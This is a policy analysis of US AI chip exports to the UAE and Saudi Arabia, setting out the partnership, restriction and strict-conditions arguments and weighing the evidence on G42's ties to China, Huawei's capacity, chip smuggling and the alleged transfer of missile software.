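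Huawei had few chips to spare. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Just Security cites public reporting that put the figure at about 400,000, but judges that even this would probably fall short of demand inside China.

Estimates for 2026 also account for chip quality. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million from American companies. The B300 is the processor in the GB300, of which the Commerce Department approved 70,000 for G42 and Humain in November 2025. Replacing those two orders would have taken at least two-fifths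 of Huawei's expected 2026 output, and all of it on the lower estimate. The UAE was reportedly promised 500,000 chips a year, more than three times the higher estimate.

David Feith, who held a senior technology post on President Trump's National Security Council, wants tighter controls, so he has reason to choose figures that make Huawei look weak. But Huawei's conduct also suggests weakness. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company could not meet demand in September 2026 and had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, blaming a component shortage. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, which would make 160,000 Huawei chips equivalent to roughly 20,000 to 32,000 of Nvidia's. G42's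 approval in November 2025 covered slightly more than that.

Huawei is still trying to export its Ascend chips. In August 2026 it bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 of them, according to Stan (2026), *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. The chips would do the work of only a few hundred top Nvidia processors, but the State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft because the sale would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips.

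In September, Malaysia was considering Huawei's chips for a $494 million state AI project despite a US warning about them (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). Huawei is also considering selling them in Latin America, according to its regional cloud chief (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

American officials who favour the Gulf deals worry less about what Huawei can ship today than about it winning customers now and supplying them in bulk later, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The longer-term worry is more plausible. Huawei plans new chips for 2027 and 2028, each with twice the computing power of the one before, and it is leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. Many government projects also don't need a frontier-scale cluster.

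Washington therefore has a reason to compete for modest government systems, where a few thousand Chinese chips could be enough. The evidence does not show that Huawei could equip a campus the size of Abu Dhabi's, now or in the next year or so. A Gulf company that could not buy enough Nvidia chips could rent American computing power in another country instead of turning to Huawei.

### The case for restriction

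The sceptics believe computing power is the clearest American advantage over China. Feith calls it China's "principal chokepoint" in AI. If that is right, Washington should be slow to put large quantities of chips where China might reach them. The Gulf states keep close ties with Beijing, and their AI companies answer to their rulers. The United States also can't easily get technology back once it has left, so a mistaken export may be permanent, unlike most harm from a delay.

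Plenty of evidence suggests that the Gulf states hedge between the United States and China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both held military exercises with China in the two years before the May 2025 deals, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's Carnegie Endowment commentary, *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (2025). Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* adds that TAMM, a UAE government services platform, runs on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud, and that Huawei's cloud business is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. Just Security notes that much of the money the Gulf states have promised to American projects comes from selling oil to China.

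A country that exports oil has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its biggest customers, so none of this is evidence of bad faith. The sceptics argue that Beijing can put pressure on the Gulf governments. If it asked for access to a data centre in return for, say, a long-term oil contract, those governments would have something to gain by agreeing.

The companies would find it hard to resist if their rulers did agree. An American cloud company could challenge an improper government order in court, but at G42 such an order could come from the chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. Just Security also says a Gulf government might one day try to seize the chips, if AI became important enough to justify the breach with Washington.

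After BIS upgraded the UAE, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, wrote to the commerce secretary to complain that his department had offered no evidence that the UAE had "fully cut off AI and technology cooperation with China" (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked what had changed in the UAE's conduct and whether the Defense, State and Energy departments had agreed to the upgrade. They also requested the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls.

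The letter overstates the change by describing the UAE's old country groups, D:3 and D:4, as subject to US arms embargoes. Those embargoes apply to Group D:5, which did not include the UAE. The letter's main complaint still holds, because BIS praised the country's export controls in general terms and cited no findings about the UAE's dealings with China. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar complaint about diversion and also alleged corruption over Emirati dealings with the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

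Supporters of the deals reply that the Gulf states are friends. Sacks said in Riyadh that there was "not a risk" of American technology falling into the wrong hands through "a friend like Saudi Arabia." The Center on Global Energy Policy answers that a leak doesn't have to be intentional. Chinese or Russian spies will take an interest in advanced hardware and software anywhere, and may find it easier to reach in a foreign data centre. For that reason, the centre calls the policy "almost impossible to reverse."

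Feith also disputes Nvidia's claim that controls push China to make better chips. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable US restrictions, so he thinks Beijing would pursue its own chips in any case. The Center on Global Energy Policy is less sure and suggests controls may have encouraged Huawei's Ascend chips and the rise of DeepSeek. Both may be partly right. Beijing wanted independence from American suppliers before the controls, but Chinese companies had little reason to buy inferior local chips while they could still get Nvidia's.

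Some objections would hold even if nothing ever reached China. An unnamed administration official said the G42 deal could mean that the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 is in the UAE instead of the United States. Senate Democrats argued that the sales would deprive American developers of scarce chips. If companies can build quickly in Abu Dhabi, they may also press less hard for the permits and power lines they need at home.

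Few of these critics want a complete ban. Feith supports a bill that would speed up exports to trusted partners, and the two representatives asked for a justification rather than a reversal. The critics want the UAE to prove itself before it gets the chips, while the administration has preferred to extend trust first and watch for problems.

### Five suspected paths to China

The sceptics worry about several kinds of leak, and a measure that blocks one may do nothing about another. Gulf investment in American companies also creates different routes for leaks than chip exports do.

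| Path | How it would work | Do shares in a US company open it? | Do US chips in the Gulf open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale of hardware | Someone moves servers out of a Gulf data centre, or orders more than it needs, and sells them on to China | No | Yes |
| Remote access | A Chinese company rents computing time, perhaps through a foreign subsidiary | No | Yes |
| Copied weights | A hacker or an employee copies a model from the machines that run it | Not normally | Yes, if a US developer runs its model there |
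| Staff and research ties | People who learn to build or run large AI systems take the knowledge to Chinese employers or partners | Only if a joint project comes with the shares | Yes |
| Shareholder information | An investor passes on confidential briefings about products or plans | Yes | No |

Shares alone therefore open only the least valuable path. A Chinese competitor might learn from a briefing when an American developer plans to release its next model and roughly what the model will do, but not how to build it. This supports Amodei's distinction between taking Gulf money and putting chips in the Gulf. The distinction weakens when investment and chips come together, as when Humain bought shares in xAI and planned a data centre with it. American investment in a Gulf company can also open the staff path.

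Resale is the most familiar danger, and smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China through other countries. It also leaves the most evidence, because an inspector can count the servers and find some missing. That count would not reveal copied model weights or the departure of engineers.

Feith worries about remote access because export controls traditionally apply when an item crosses a border, and a company can rent chips without moving them across one. The Biden administration wrote a restriction on remote access in its last days, but the Trump administration dropped it.

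On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a new restriction, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres and chip exporters must check who owns their customers. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. The restriction also would not cover a Chinese company that rents only a little computing power, so its effect will depend on how BIS applies the word "significant."

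The November restriction probably covers G42, even though G42 can buy chips without a licence. BIS wrote in July that a company's approved status does not override controls based on how it uses the chips, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the restriction as such a control. If the restriction does cover G42, BIS has narrowed the gap that the July rule left for companies renting G42's chips.

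The November rule also formally repealed the Biden-era diffusion rule. Leftover provisions of the diffusion rule had been the legal basis for BIS's main chip control on the UAE, and BIS's summary of the November rule does not explain what the repeal means for that control. The November rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of their higher risk of diversion. BIS tightened its terms for these five countries four months after relaxing them for the UAE, which is not on the list.

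### The case for strict conditions

Analysts who favour strict conditions agree with the administration that the United States gains if the Gulf builds on American technology, and with the sceptics that Gulf interests only partly match American ones. They conclude that Washington should sell, but only on terms that bind the buyer and that US officials can check.

They also draw a different lesson from Huawei's weakness, which is that Washington can ask for a lot if the Gulf has no other supplier on this scale. Some Trump officials argued in 2025 that Nvidia's dominance allowed tougher security conditions, while others wanted to move fast before Huawei caught up. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy thought American leverage at the time was "likely the greatest the country will have for years to come."

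Their Carnegie commentary proposes these terms:

- The United States should limit the number of chips and divide them among several companies. If one company gets a large share, it should be a joint venture with an American company or a subsidiary of one.
- Companies that receive many chips should end their financial and ownership links with China and other US adversaries, and remove equipment from those countries.
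- Large data centres that develop or run advanced models should follow the National Security Agency's guidance on AI security. They should also meet the standard that federal contractors must meet to handle unclassified government data.
- Chinese customers should not be able to use the chips remotely to train advanced models or for military or intelligence work.
- Nobody should re-export or transfer the chips without US permission, and their owners should report regularly on where they are and how they are protected.
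- Gulf governments should restrict their own investment in Chinese AI and chip companies.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would still let Chinese companies buy ordinary cloud services, because a customer that relies on foreign computers is easier to influence than one forced to build its own. They also want the host government to guarantee the terms in law.

These analysts offer a rough scale for judging the number of chips. Tens of thousands over two to three years would be a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on course to build frontier-scale data centres, and over a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. The November 2025 approvals, at about 88,000 H100-equivalents each for G42 and Humain, fall near the low end. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of Stargate UAE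 would hold about 253,000. The scale dates from May 2025, and the leading clusters have grown since, so a given number of chips is now further from the frontier. But the July 2026 rule sets no limit for G42, and the analysts would probably object to that most.

The requirement that G42 become a US company looks like a version of the Carnegie proposal. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted American ownership so that a US company would be responsible if something went wrong. If G42 could meet the requirement while its chairman kept control, little of that benefit would remain.

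Lawfare focuses on what Washington could gain besides security. It suggests making continued access to chips depend on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese AI. Aramco's venture capital arm, for example, joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024, when US investors faced limits or bans on backing such companies. Lawfare would also ask Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services with American ones and to invest as much in US data centres as American companies invest in the Gulf's. It suggests Gulf money could pay for American cloud services in poorer countries, as Microsoft and G42 planned to do in Kenya. It considers a complete break with Chinese AI unrealistic.

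Chavez focuses more on how the rules fit together, and proposes three layers. An agreement between governments would limit where the chips go, how many there are and what buyers may use them for. Standard reporting and inspection rules, like those BIS wrote for its Validated End User programme, would apply to every large data centre of concern. Contracts like the one between Microsoft and G42 would govern daily operations. He would also give BIS more technical staff and post AI specialists to major US embassies.

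One of his reasons is a problem he calls drift. Suppose a Gulf operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building. Each change is small and follows the rules, but the site ends up far larger than the one US officials reviewed. Drift has become more likely in the UAE since July 2026, because G42's new orders no longer prompt a licence review.

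#### Four Gulf deals compared

Chavez compared four deals by how much control Americans kept in each. The table shows what was public in October 2025, when CSET published his study.

| Deal | Who runs the computers | Who owns the site | Safeguards beyond ordinary export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | Microsoft runs its cloud; G42 runs the building | G42 | The assurance agreement and a joint compliance committee |
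| Stargate UAE | US companies were expected to run the AI systems; G42 runs the building | G42 | A general agreement between the two governments |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain builds and runs AI models | Not public | None published |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | None published |

Microsoft's deal gave the United States the most control and Nvidia's the least. Nvidia agreed to sell Humain 18,000 chips for a first phase, and Humain would run them itself. The other two deals in the table are harder to rank. Stargate UAE was backed by an agreement between governments but gave the local partner a stronger role. Amazon and Humain planned to invest more than $5 billion in a group of data centres in Saudi Arabia. Amazon's cloud division would run the servers day to day, but there was no published security agreement.

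The assurance agreement is the tightest of the deals, but Chavez concludes that it appears to cover only the cloud systems Microsoft itself operates inside G42's data centres. It would not cover chips that G42 buys from Nvidia and runs on its own, and the compliance committee, which is supposed to meet every quarter, would have no authority over them.

Later decisions have also changed the order. Humain, which was in the loosest deal on the list, still needs export licences, while G42 doesn't. The US government may therefore have more control over Humain's new purchases than over G42's.

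#### The cost of strict terms

Strict terms take time to negotiate and enforce. Chavez warns that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu won't wait while Washington designs the perfect system. He thinks the Validated End User programme's demanding requirements may partly explain why no Gulf company appears to have qualified.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also want Washington to keep the power to interrupt the chip supply, which conflicts with the UAE's request for a supply that Washington can't easily interrupt. They consider the threat to refuse future licences Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years. They acknowledge that foreign governments will want to avoid this kind of threat.

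A published rule that tied chip supply to the buyer's conduct might satisfy both sides, because a buyer that kept its promises would know it would keep receiving chips. Hussain, who is sympathetic to the UAE, suggests a similar arrangement in which each year's imports would depend on how well the UAE had complied so far, and location trackers in the chips would help verify compliance. The partnership and strict-conditions camps are closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

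### Three questions that divide the camps

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how far the United States should help authoritarian governments acquire a powerful technology. But much of it depends on three questions of fact, and each camp's position implies a prediction about them.

| Question | Partnership | Restriction | Strict conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have Gulf companies cut their Chinese ties and kept US technology away from China? | Yes, because they have more to lose in Washington than to gain in Beijing | Only partly, and some ties will continue under other names | Yes where a binding term requires it, less reliably elsewhere |
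| Can the United States check that they keep their promises? | Yes, with the cooperation of companies such as G42 | Not well enough, because remote use and copied models leave little trace | Yes for the most important terms, if the buyer must report and BIS has enough staff |
| Will Washington hold to its conditions? | Yes, and the threat of losing access will usually be enough | No, because investment and diplomacy will take priority | Only if the conditions are hard for an administration to waive |

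The second question affects how to read the evidence on the first. If US officials can inspect Gulf data centres properly and find nothing wrong, that is good evidence for the partnership view. If they can't inspect them properly, the lack of a known leak is to be expected whether or not technology has reached China.

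## Has G42 cut its Chinese ties, and has technology reached China?

Neither G42 nor its critics have published much about the company's dealings with China. Most of the critics are unnamed US officials talking to newspapers, and G42 has usually answered with a short denial. But G42 has admitted some of its Chinese business, and there is little doubt about who controls the company.

Whether a company has ties to China is also a separate question from whether its technology reaches China. A company can buy Chinese servers for years without giving China anything except money. Smugglers can also get servers to China from a company that has no Chinese partners.

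### Huawei and BGI

Huawei provided G42's technology infrastructure until the end of 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, acknowledged the relationship when he promised to phase out purchases. An American partner such as Microsoft risked having its software run beside machines that Huawei had built and perhaps still maintained.

G42's work with BGI, a Chinese genetics company, grew during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the two set up a large testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi. The UAE donated test kits to Nevada, and the Associated Press reported in October 2020 that US officials had warned the state not to use them. In March 2023 the Commerce Department put several BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List because it feared their genetic data could help the Chinese government monitor people.

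US officials later warned that the donated tests might have given China access to Americans' genetic information, Fortune reported. No public account shows that any American's data reached BGI through G42. Xiao said the company made sure that nothing sensitive leaked from its data centre link in the United States.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported in November 2023 that US national security officials had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence officers about China. The US officials feared Beijing was using its relationship with the company to spy on the United States. Xiao replied that G42 had safeguards to protect its data, according to The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations* (2023).

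According to The Decoder, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council was one of the officials who raised the issue in Abu Dhabi. He knew the concerns well, so his public praise for the Microsoft deal seven months later is some evidence that G42 had moved in the direction Washington wanted. But he was also defending his own administration's policy, and he was talking about Huawei, not G42's other dealings with China.

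#### The House committee's letter

Mike Gallagher made the most detailed public accusations in a January 2024 letter. He asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. Ten of the 13 have names that place them in mainland China or Hong Kong, including G42 Shanghai Investment.

The evidence in the letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) is uneven. The main charge is that Xiao ran or was affiliated with a network of companies that "materially support" China's military and its human rights abuses. To support this, the committee cites documents it reviewed but did not publish. Most of the letter's other claims come from newspapers and research reports, which readers can look up.

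Some of the accusations are only loosely connected to AI technology reaching China. The letter describes DarkMatter, an Emirati company it calls a corporate affiliate of G42, as a maker of spyware that can target dissidents, journalists and US companies. It says Xiao held leadership posts at a DarkMatter subsidiary called Pegasus (unrelated to the Israeli spyware of that name) and was executive director of its Beijing branch, but it gives no example of the branch passing on American technology.

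The letter also raises concerns about research at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, where Xiao held a leadership post. It says the university had extensive relationships with Chinese universities that were subject to US export controls. The university's chairman had written in Chinese state media in favour of sharing AI knowledge. No published condition on G42 covers the university.

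The committee's letter describes a scientist who did Pentagon-funded research in California while enrolled in a Chinese state talent programme and later founded an AI institute in Beijing. It connects him to G42 through joint projects with a G42 subsidiary. The committee's web summary, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), says he "stole" millions of dollars' worth of research, but the letter does not accuse him of theft.

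#### G42's answer

G42 categorically denied connections to the Chinese government or its "military industrial complex." It admitted partnerships with some Chinese companies but called them standard industry practice, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024).

G42 also said that its strategy in advanced technologies since 2022 had been to align fully with US partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies" (Cabral, 2024, *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*). That is hard to reconcile with its other known activities. In 2022, G42 launched a technology investment fund headquartered in Shanghai. In December 2023, it still owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and was only beginning to phase out Huawei hardware. G42 could reply that owning shares and using Huawei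 hardware don't count as engagement in advanced technologies, but that would be a narrow reading of its own statement.

Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to explain by 2 February 2024 why it had left any of the companies off the Entity List. No explanation is public, and G42 is not on the list. Its absence doesn't show that the department cleared it, because the administration was by then negotiating terms with G42 and Microsoft and had a reason not to blacklist G42.

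In July 2024, three months after Microsoft's investment, two House committee chairmen wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had "active ties" to Chinese-linked entities, including some that were working to evade US sanctions and export controls. The letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, does not name these entities, and outsiders can't check the claim. If the chairmen were right, G42 had at best partly kept its promise to break with China by then.

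CIA operative Jonny Gannon investigated G42's links with China and later took a role helping Abu Dhabi meet American security demands, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. The move suggests that at least one person who had looked closely at G42 thought the problem could be fixed.

### The China fund and Lunate

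In February 2024, news came out that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Gallagher said he was glad to see G42 "reduce its investment exposure" to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). The article does not name a buyer, and G42 did not respond to a request for comment.

Five months later, Bloomberg (2024) reported that the Abu Dhabi investment firm Lunate had taken over management of G42's China-focused fund, 42XFund. The fund had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. G42 had started it with $10 billion, and a former head of strategic investments at JD.com ran its Shanghai office, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42’s China-focused fund is now run by Lunate*. It is unclear how much of the $10 billion the fund invested, or how much of that went to China.

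Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. G42 referred questions to the fund, which did not answer. Lunate declined to comment, and the UAE government did not respond.

The transfer moved the fund from one of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies to another. He chairs G42 and is its controlling shareholder. Bloomberg described Lunate as a unit of International Holding Company, a listed conglomerate that he also chairs and that his private firm, Royal Group, majority-owns. Other accounts name Chimera Investment, also part of Royal Group, as Lunate's majority owner.

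Bloomberg reports that G42 reached a secret deal with the Biden administration in 2023 to turn away from Beijing, but that it was not clear what G42 had agreed to do with its Chinese assets. It is therefore unclear whether transferring them to Lunate broke the deal. The transfer may have been enough if the deal required only that G42 itself give up the assets, but it achieved very little if the purpose was to stop the people who run G42 from having money at stake in China. A sale to an unrelated buyer would have met the deal's terms on either reading.

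After the transfer, G42's managers no longer had to look after investments in Chinese technology companies, and they had less reason to meet those companies' executives. But Sheikh Tahnoon still had assets in China that Beijing could threaten. The sceptics worry about this kind of pressure, and it would work just as well on the owner of Lunate as on the owner of G42.

However, the transfer is not evidence that any technology reached China. Buying shares in ByteDance sends money to China, or to whoever sold the shares. G42's reported $100 million stake was less than 0.05% of a company worth over $200 billion, far too little to give either side much influence over the other. The transfer also does not show that G42 staff kept working on the fund, or that Lunate has kept the shares since 2024.

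Senate Banking Democrats wrote that the reporting suggests G42 "attempted to obfuscate its ties" by moving the holdings. A simpler explanation is that Sheikh Tahnoon wanted to keep a profitable investment while also getting the Microsoft deal. Bloomberg reported that the move raised questions about the spirit of G42's deal with Washington, but did not report an attempt to hide anything.

Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever break with China completely. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, answered that the UAE and the United States had made "substantial progress" in securing critical technologies, Bloomberg reported. He did not mention the fund.

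In November 2025, Lunate was in talks to put $1 billion into MGX but had made no final decision, according to The Week's *Abu Dhabi’s Lunate in talks to commit $1 billion* (2025). The investment would mean that the firm that took over the Chinese fund also had money in the one that owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. An outside investor in MGX would normally receive reports on the fund's value, not briefings from the labs, so the shared chairman remains the more direct connection between the Chinese and American investments.

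### Helberg's testimony

Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg made the firmest official statement in G42's favour before a House committee on 24 February 2026. When a Democratic congresswoman asked about G42's earlier ties to China, he said that "to the best of his knowledge" they had been severed and that "we did a very thorough due diligence," according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), a repost of an article from the business outlet AGBI. He added that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" to address American concerns.

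Helberg's testimony counts for more than a company's press release because he probably had access to intelligence that the public can't see, and misleading Congress would have been a serious risk for him. But the State Department has not published the review, so nobody outside government can tell whether it covered only G42 or also Lunate and the rest of Royal Group. Helberg is also an economic official who told the same hearing that "we want to export AI chips."

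Combs reports that Helberg also said the UAE works to address Washington's concerns about "various transactions involving China" when they are raised. Helberg added that the US has similar worries about most of its partners, including Canada. So even on the administration's account, Emirati dealings with China continued to cause concern, and the UAE responded case by case, once American officials had noticed them.

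The evidence that G42 has removed Huawei's equipment is similar. US officials, Microsoft's supporters and G42 all describe the removal as done or agreed, and TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* treats it as public record. The claim is probably true, since Microsoft has audit rights and a seat on G42's board. But no one has published an inspection report or a date by which the last Huawei machine was gone.

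### Other Emirati and Saudi links with China

The UAE as a whole has not broken with Chinese technology. Huawei and Alibaba provide cloud services in the country, and Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai in October 2025. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, advises US officials to ask what the Emirati government is doing to ensure that companies other than G42 also cut their AI ties to China.

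These clouds are legal businesses that compete openly with Microsoft and Amazon. They add to the risk of diversion because someone could drive a stolen server from a licensed data centre to a Chinese-run one within the UAE without passing through customs. There is no public sign that anyone has done so.

The military relationship is more worrying for Washington. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to stop work on a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that it suspected had a military purpose. Leaked US intelligence from 2023 suggested that construction was continuing. According to Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*, two former senior US officials said that after the UAE refused the United States access to part of an Emirati base, American intelligence believed Chinese military personnel were deployed at the base. These reports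 bear on the claim that the Emirati state has chosen the American side, though none of them involves G42 or AI chips.

Saudi Arabia has never claimed to have made that choice. Aramco's venture arm, Prosperity7, invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying its work helped modernise China's military. Zhipu rejected the accusation.

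Prosperity7 invested months before the listing and broke no US rule by doing so. The size of its stake is not public. Aramco, the Saudi oil company behind Prosperity7, has since bought into Humain, which has a small stake in xAI through its SpaceX shares. Unless Prosperity7 has sold its stake, Aramco therefore has an interest in both a leading American AI developer and a Chinese one that Washington has blacklisted.

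Saudi money has also gone into Chinese hardware. Alat, a manufacturing company owned by the Public Investment Fund, invested $2 billion in Lenovo, the Chinese maker of computers and servers. The deal closed in January 2025, and Lenovo agreed to build a factory in Saudi Arabia. As with Zhipu, the deal sends Saudi capital to a Chinese company but does not by itself give China any American technology. Washington has obtained fewer public promises from Saudi Arabia than from the UAE, so Saudi companies have fewer that they could break.

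### The missile report

The most serious allegation of a leak came on 25 October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on intelligence that US spy agencies had obtained in 2022. According to that intelligence, G42 had supplied technology that China used to increase the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. A longer range would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

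The newspaper spoke to six people familiar with the matter, according to *India’s close Muslim friend provided China with military technology used by Pakistan* (2025). Two of them said the technology had gone to Huawei. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* reports that two of the six said it included software to optimise the missiles' flight. Such software can have civilian uses, and G42 had expanded into aeronautics and satellites, but these summaries of the newspaper's report don't identify a particular product.

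G42 rejected what it called "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent," according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). US officials disagreed about whether G42 had known that the Chinese military would use the technology. Some were cautious about the intelligence, while others were alarmed because they were also seeing other signs that the UAE was moving closer to China.

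The allegation is credible enough to take seriously because several people described the intelligence and the US government apparently acted on it. US officials went to Abu Dhabi to tell Sheikh Tahnoon that the UAE had to choose between the United States and China for its AI industry. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, reportedly warned senior Emiratis, "one strike and you're out."

But the intelligence is secret. Even if agencies are right that software moved from G42 to Huawei, they could be wrong about what the Chinese military did with it, which is much harder to observe. A former CIA expert on the Chinese military told the newspaper that China had spent the 2010s building and delivering the missiles, so the software could only have improved an existing weapon.

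The report is limited evidence about today's conditions because the alleged transfer took place in 2022 or earlier, before G42 promised to drop Huawei and signed its agreement with Microsoft. Middle East Eye notes that the UAE may not have broken any law. If the allegation is true, it shows that G42 was willing to give a Chinese company software with military value, or was careless about where the software went, when nobody had forbidden the transfer. It does not show that G42 has broken a promise to Washington.

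It also isn't clear that the technology was American. The summaries of the Financial Times report refer to G42's or Emirati technology. Senate Banking Democrats, citing the same article, wrote that G42 had reportedly provided "U.S. technology" that China used to improve its missiles. That would be a much more serious charge, because it could mean a breach of US export controls, but nothing in the summaries supports it.

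Four days after the article appeared, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, suggested that the Trump administration consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) acknowledges that the report was unconfirmed, but opens by saying that the United States may have "inadvertently green-lit funding for Chinese missile technology." Chip deals made in 2025 could not have paid for a transfer in 2022. FDD makes a better case for a new intelligence review, which it also requested.

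The administration nevertheless approved G42's purchase of Nvidia chips on 19 November, less than a month after the article. Officials did not say whether they had concluded that the old intelligence was weak, that G42 had changed since, or that the deal was worth the risk.

### Chip smuggling

Smugglers have moved American AI chips to China. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024. The UAE appears in reports about this trade, but much less often than Malaysia and Singapore.

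The clearest reference to the UAE came in January 2025, when a single unnamed source told Reuters that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been tracked out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The source did not name an Emirati company, and Reuters did not report how many chips had taken each route.

The court cases point to South-East Asia:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. The authorities suspected that the servers contained Nvidia chips and that the men had lied to suppliers about who would use them.
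- In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California over shipments of AI chips, many of which had gone to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia.
- In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.
- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the US server maker Super Micro. They allegedly used a company in South-East Asia to divert servers to China.

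No comparable prosecution over AI chips appears to centre on the UAE. BIS has also relaxed its terms for the UAE, while tightening them for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion.

This comparison favours the UAE, but by less than it seems. The cases prosecutors bring depend on where they look, and a smuggler who used a Dubai trading company might not have been caught. The UAE also has a record of helping others get round American restrictions. Biden administration officials singled it out for letting Russia sidestep sanctions, and FDD points to the Iranian shadow banking it has harboured. Smugglers could use the same traders and shipping routes to move servers.

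There have also been few chips to steal. Until this year, most of the licensed chips in the UAE were at sites run by American companies. G42's first delivery under the 2025 framework was announced in May 2026, and Humain had received its first fast Nvidia chips only a few months earlier. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, G42 said that its security controls offer "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse," but there has been little time for any failures to appear.

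### What is shown, alleged and unsupported

In the table, "shown" means the company has acknowledged the fact or it is otherwise well documented. "Alleged" means the claim depends on the word of officials or unnamed sources, even if it favours G42. "Unsupported" means no public evidence backs the claim.

| Claim | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| G42 used Huawei equipment and worked with BGI | Shown | G42 acknowledged its Chinese partnerships, and both relationships were public |
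| Aramco's venture arm invested in Zhipu | Shown | The investment was public |
| G42 has cut its Chinese ties | Alleged | Helberg said so, with a qualification, but the review is secret |
| G42's China fund moved to another of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies | Alleged, but not denied | Unnamed sources described the move; the common ownership is well documented |
| Software from G42 helped to improve Chinese missiles | Alleged and denied | Several people described secret US intelligence from 2022 |
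| The missile software was American | Unsupported | Only the Senate Democrats' report says so |
| Smugglers have sent AI chips to China through the UAE | Alleged | One unnamed source said so, without details |
| Chips have left a licensed Gulf data centre for China | Unsupported | No public case |
| A Gulf shareholder has passed a US lab's secrets to China | Unsupported | No public case |

The last two claims are closest to what Washington's conditions are meant to prevent, and the lack of a known case means different things for each. Servers are physical objects with serial numbers, so a large theft would be hard to hide for long from a supplier or inspector who checked. The absence of known thefts will become stronger evidence as more chips arrive.

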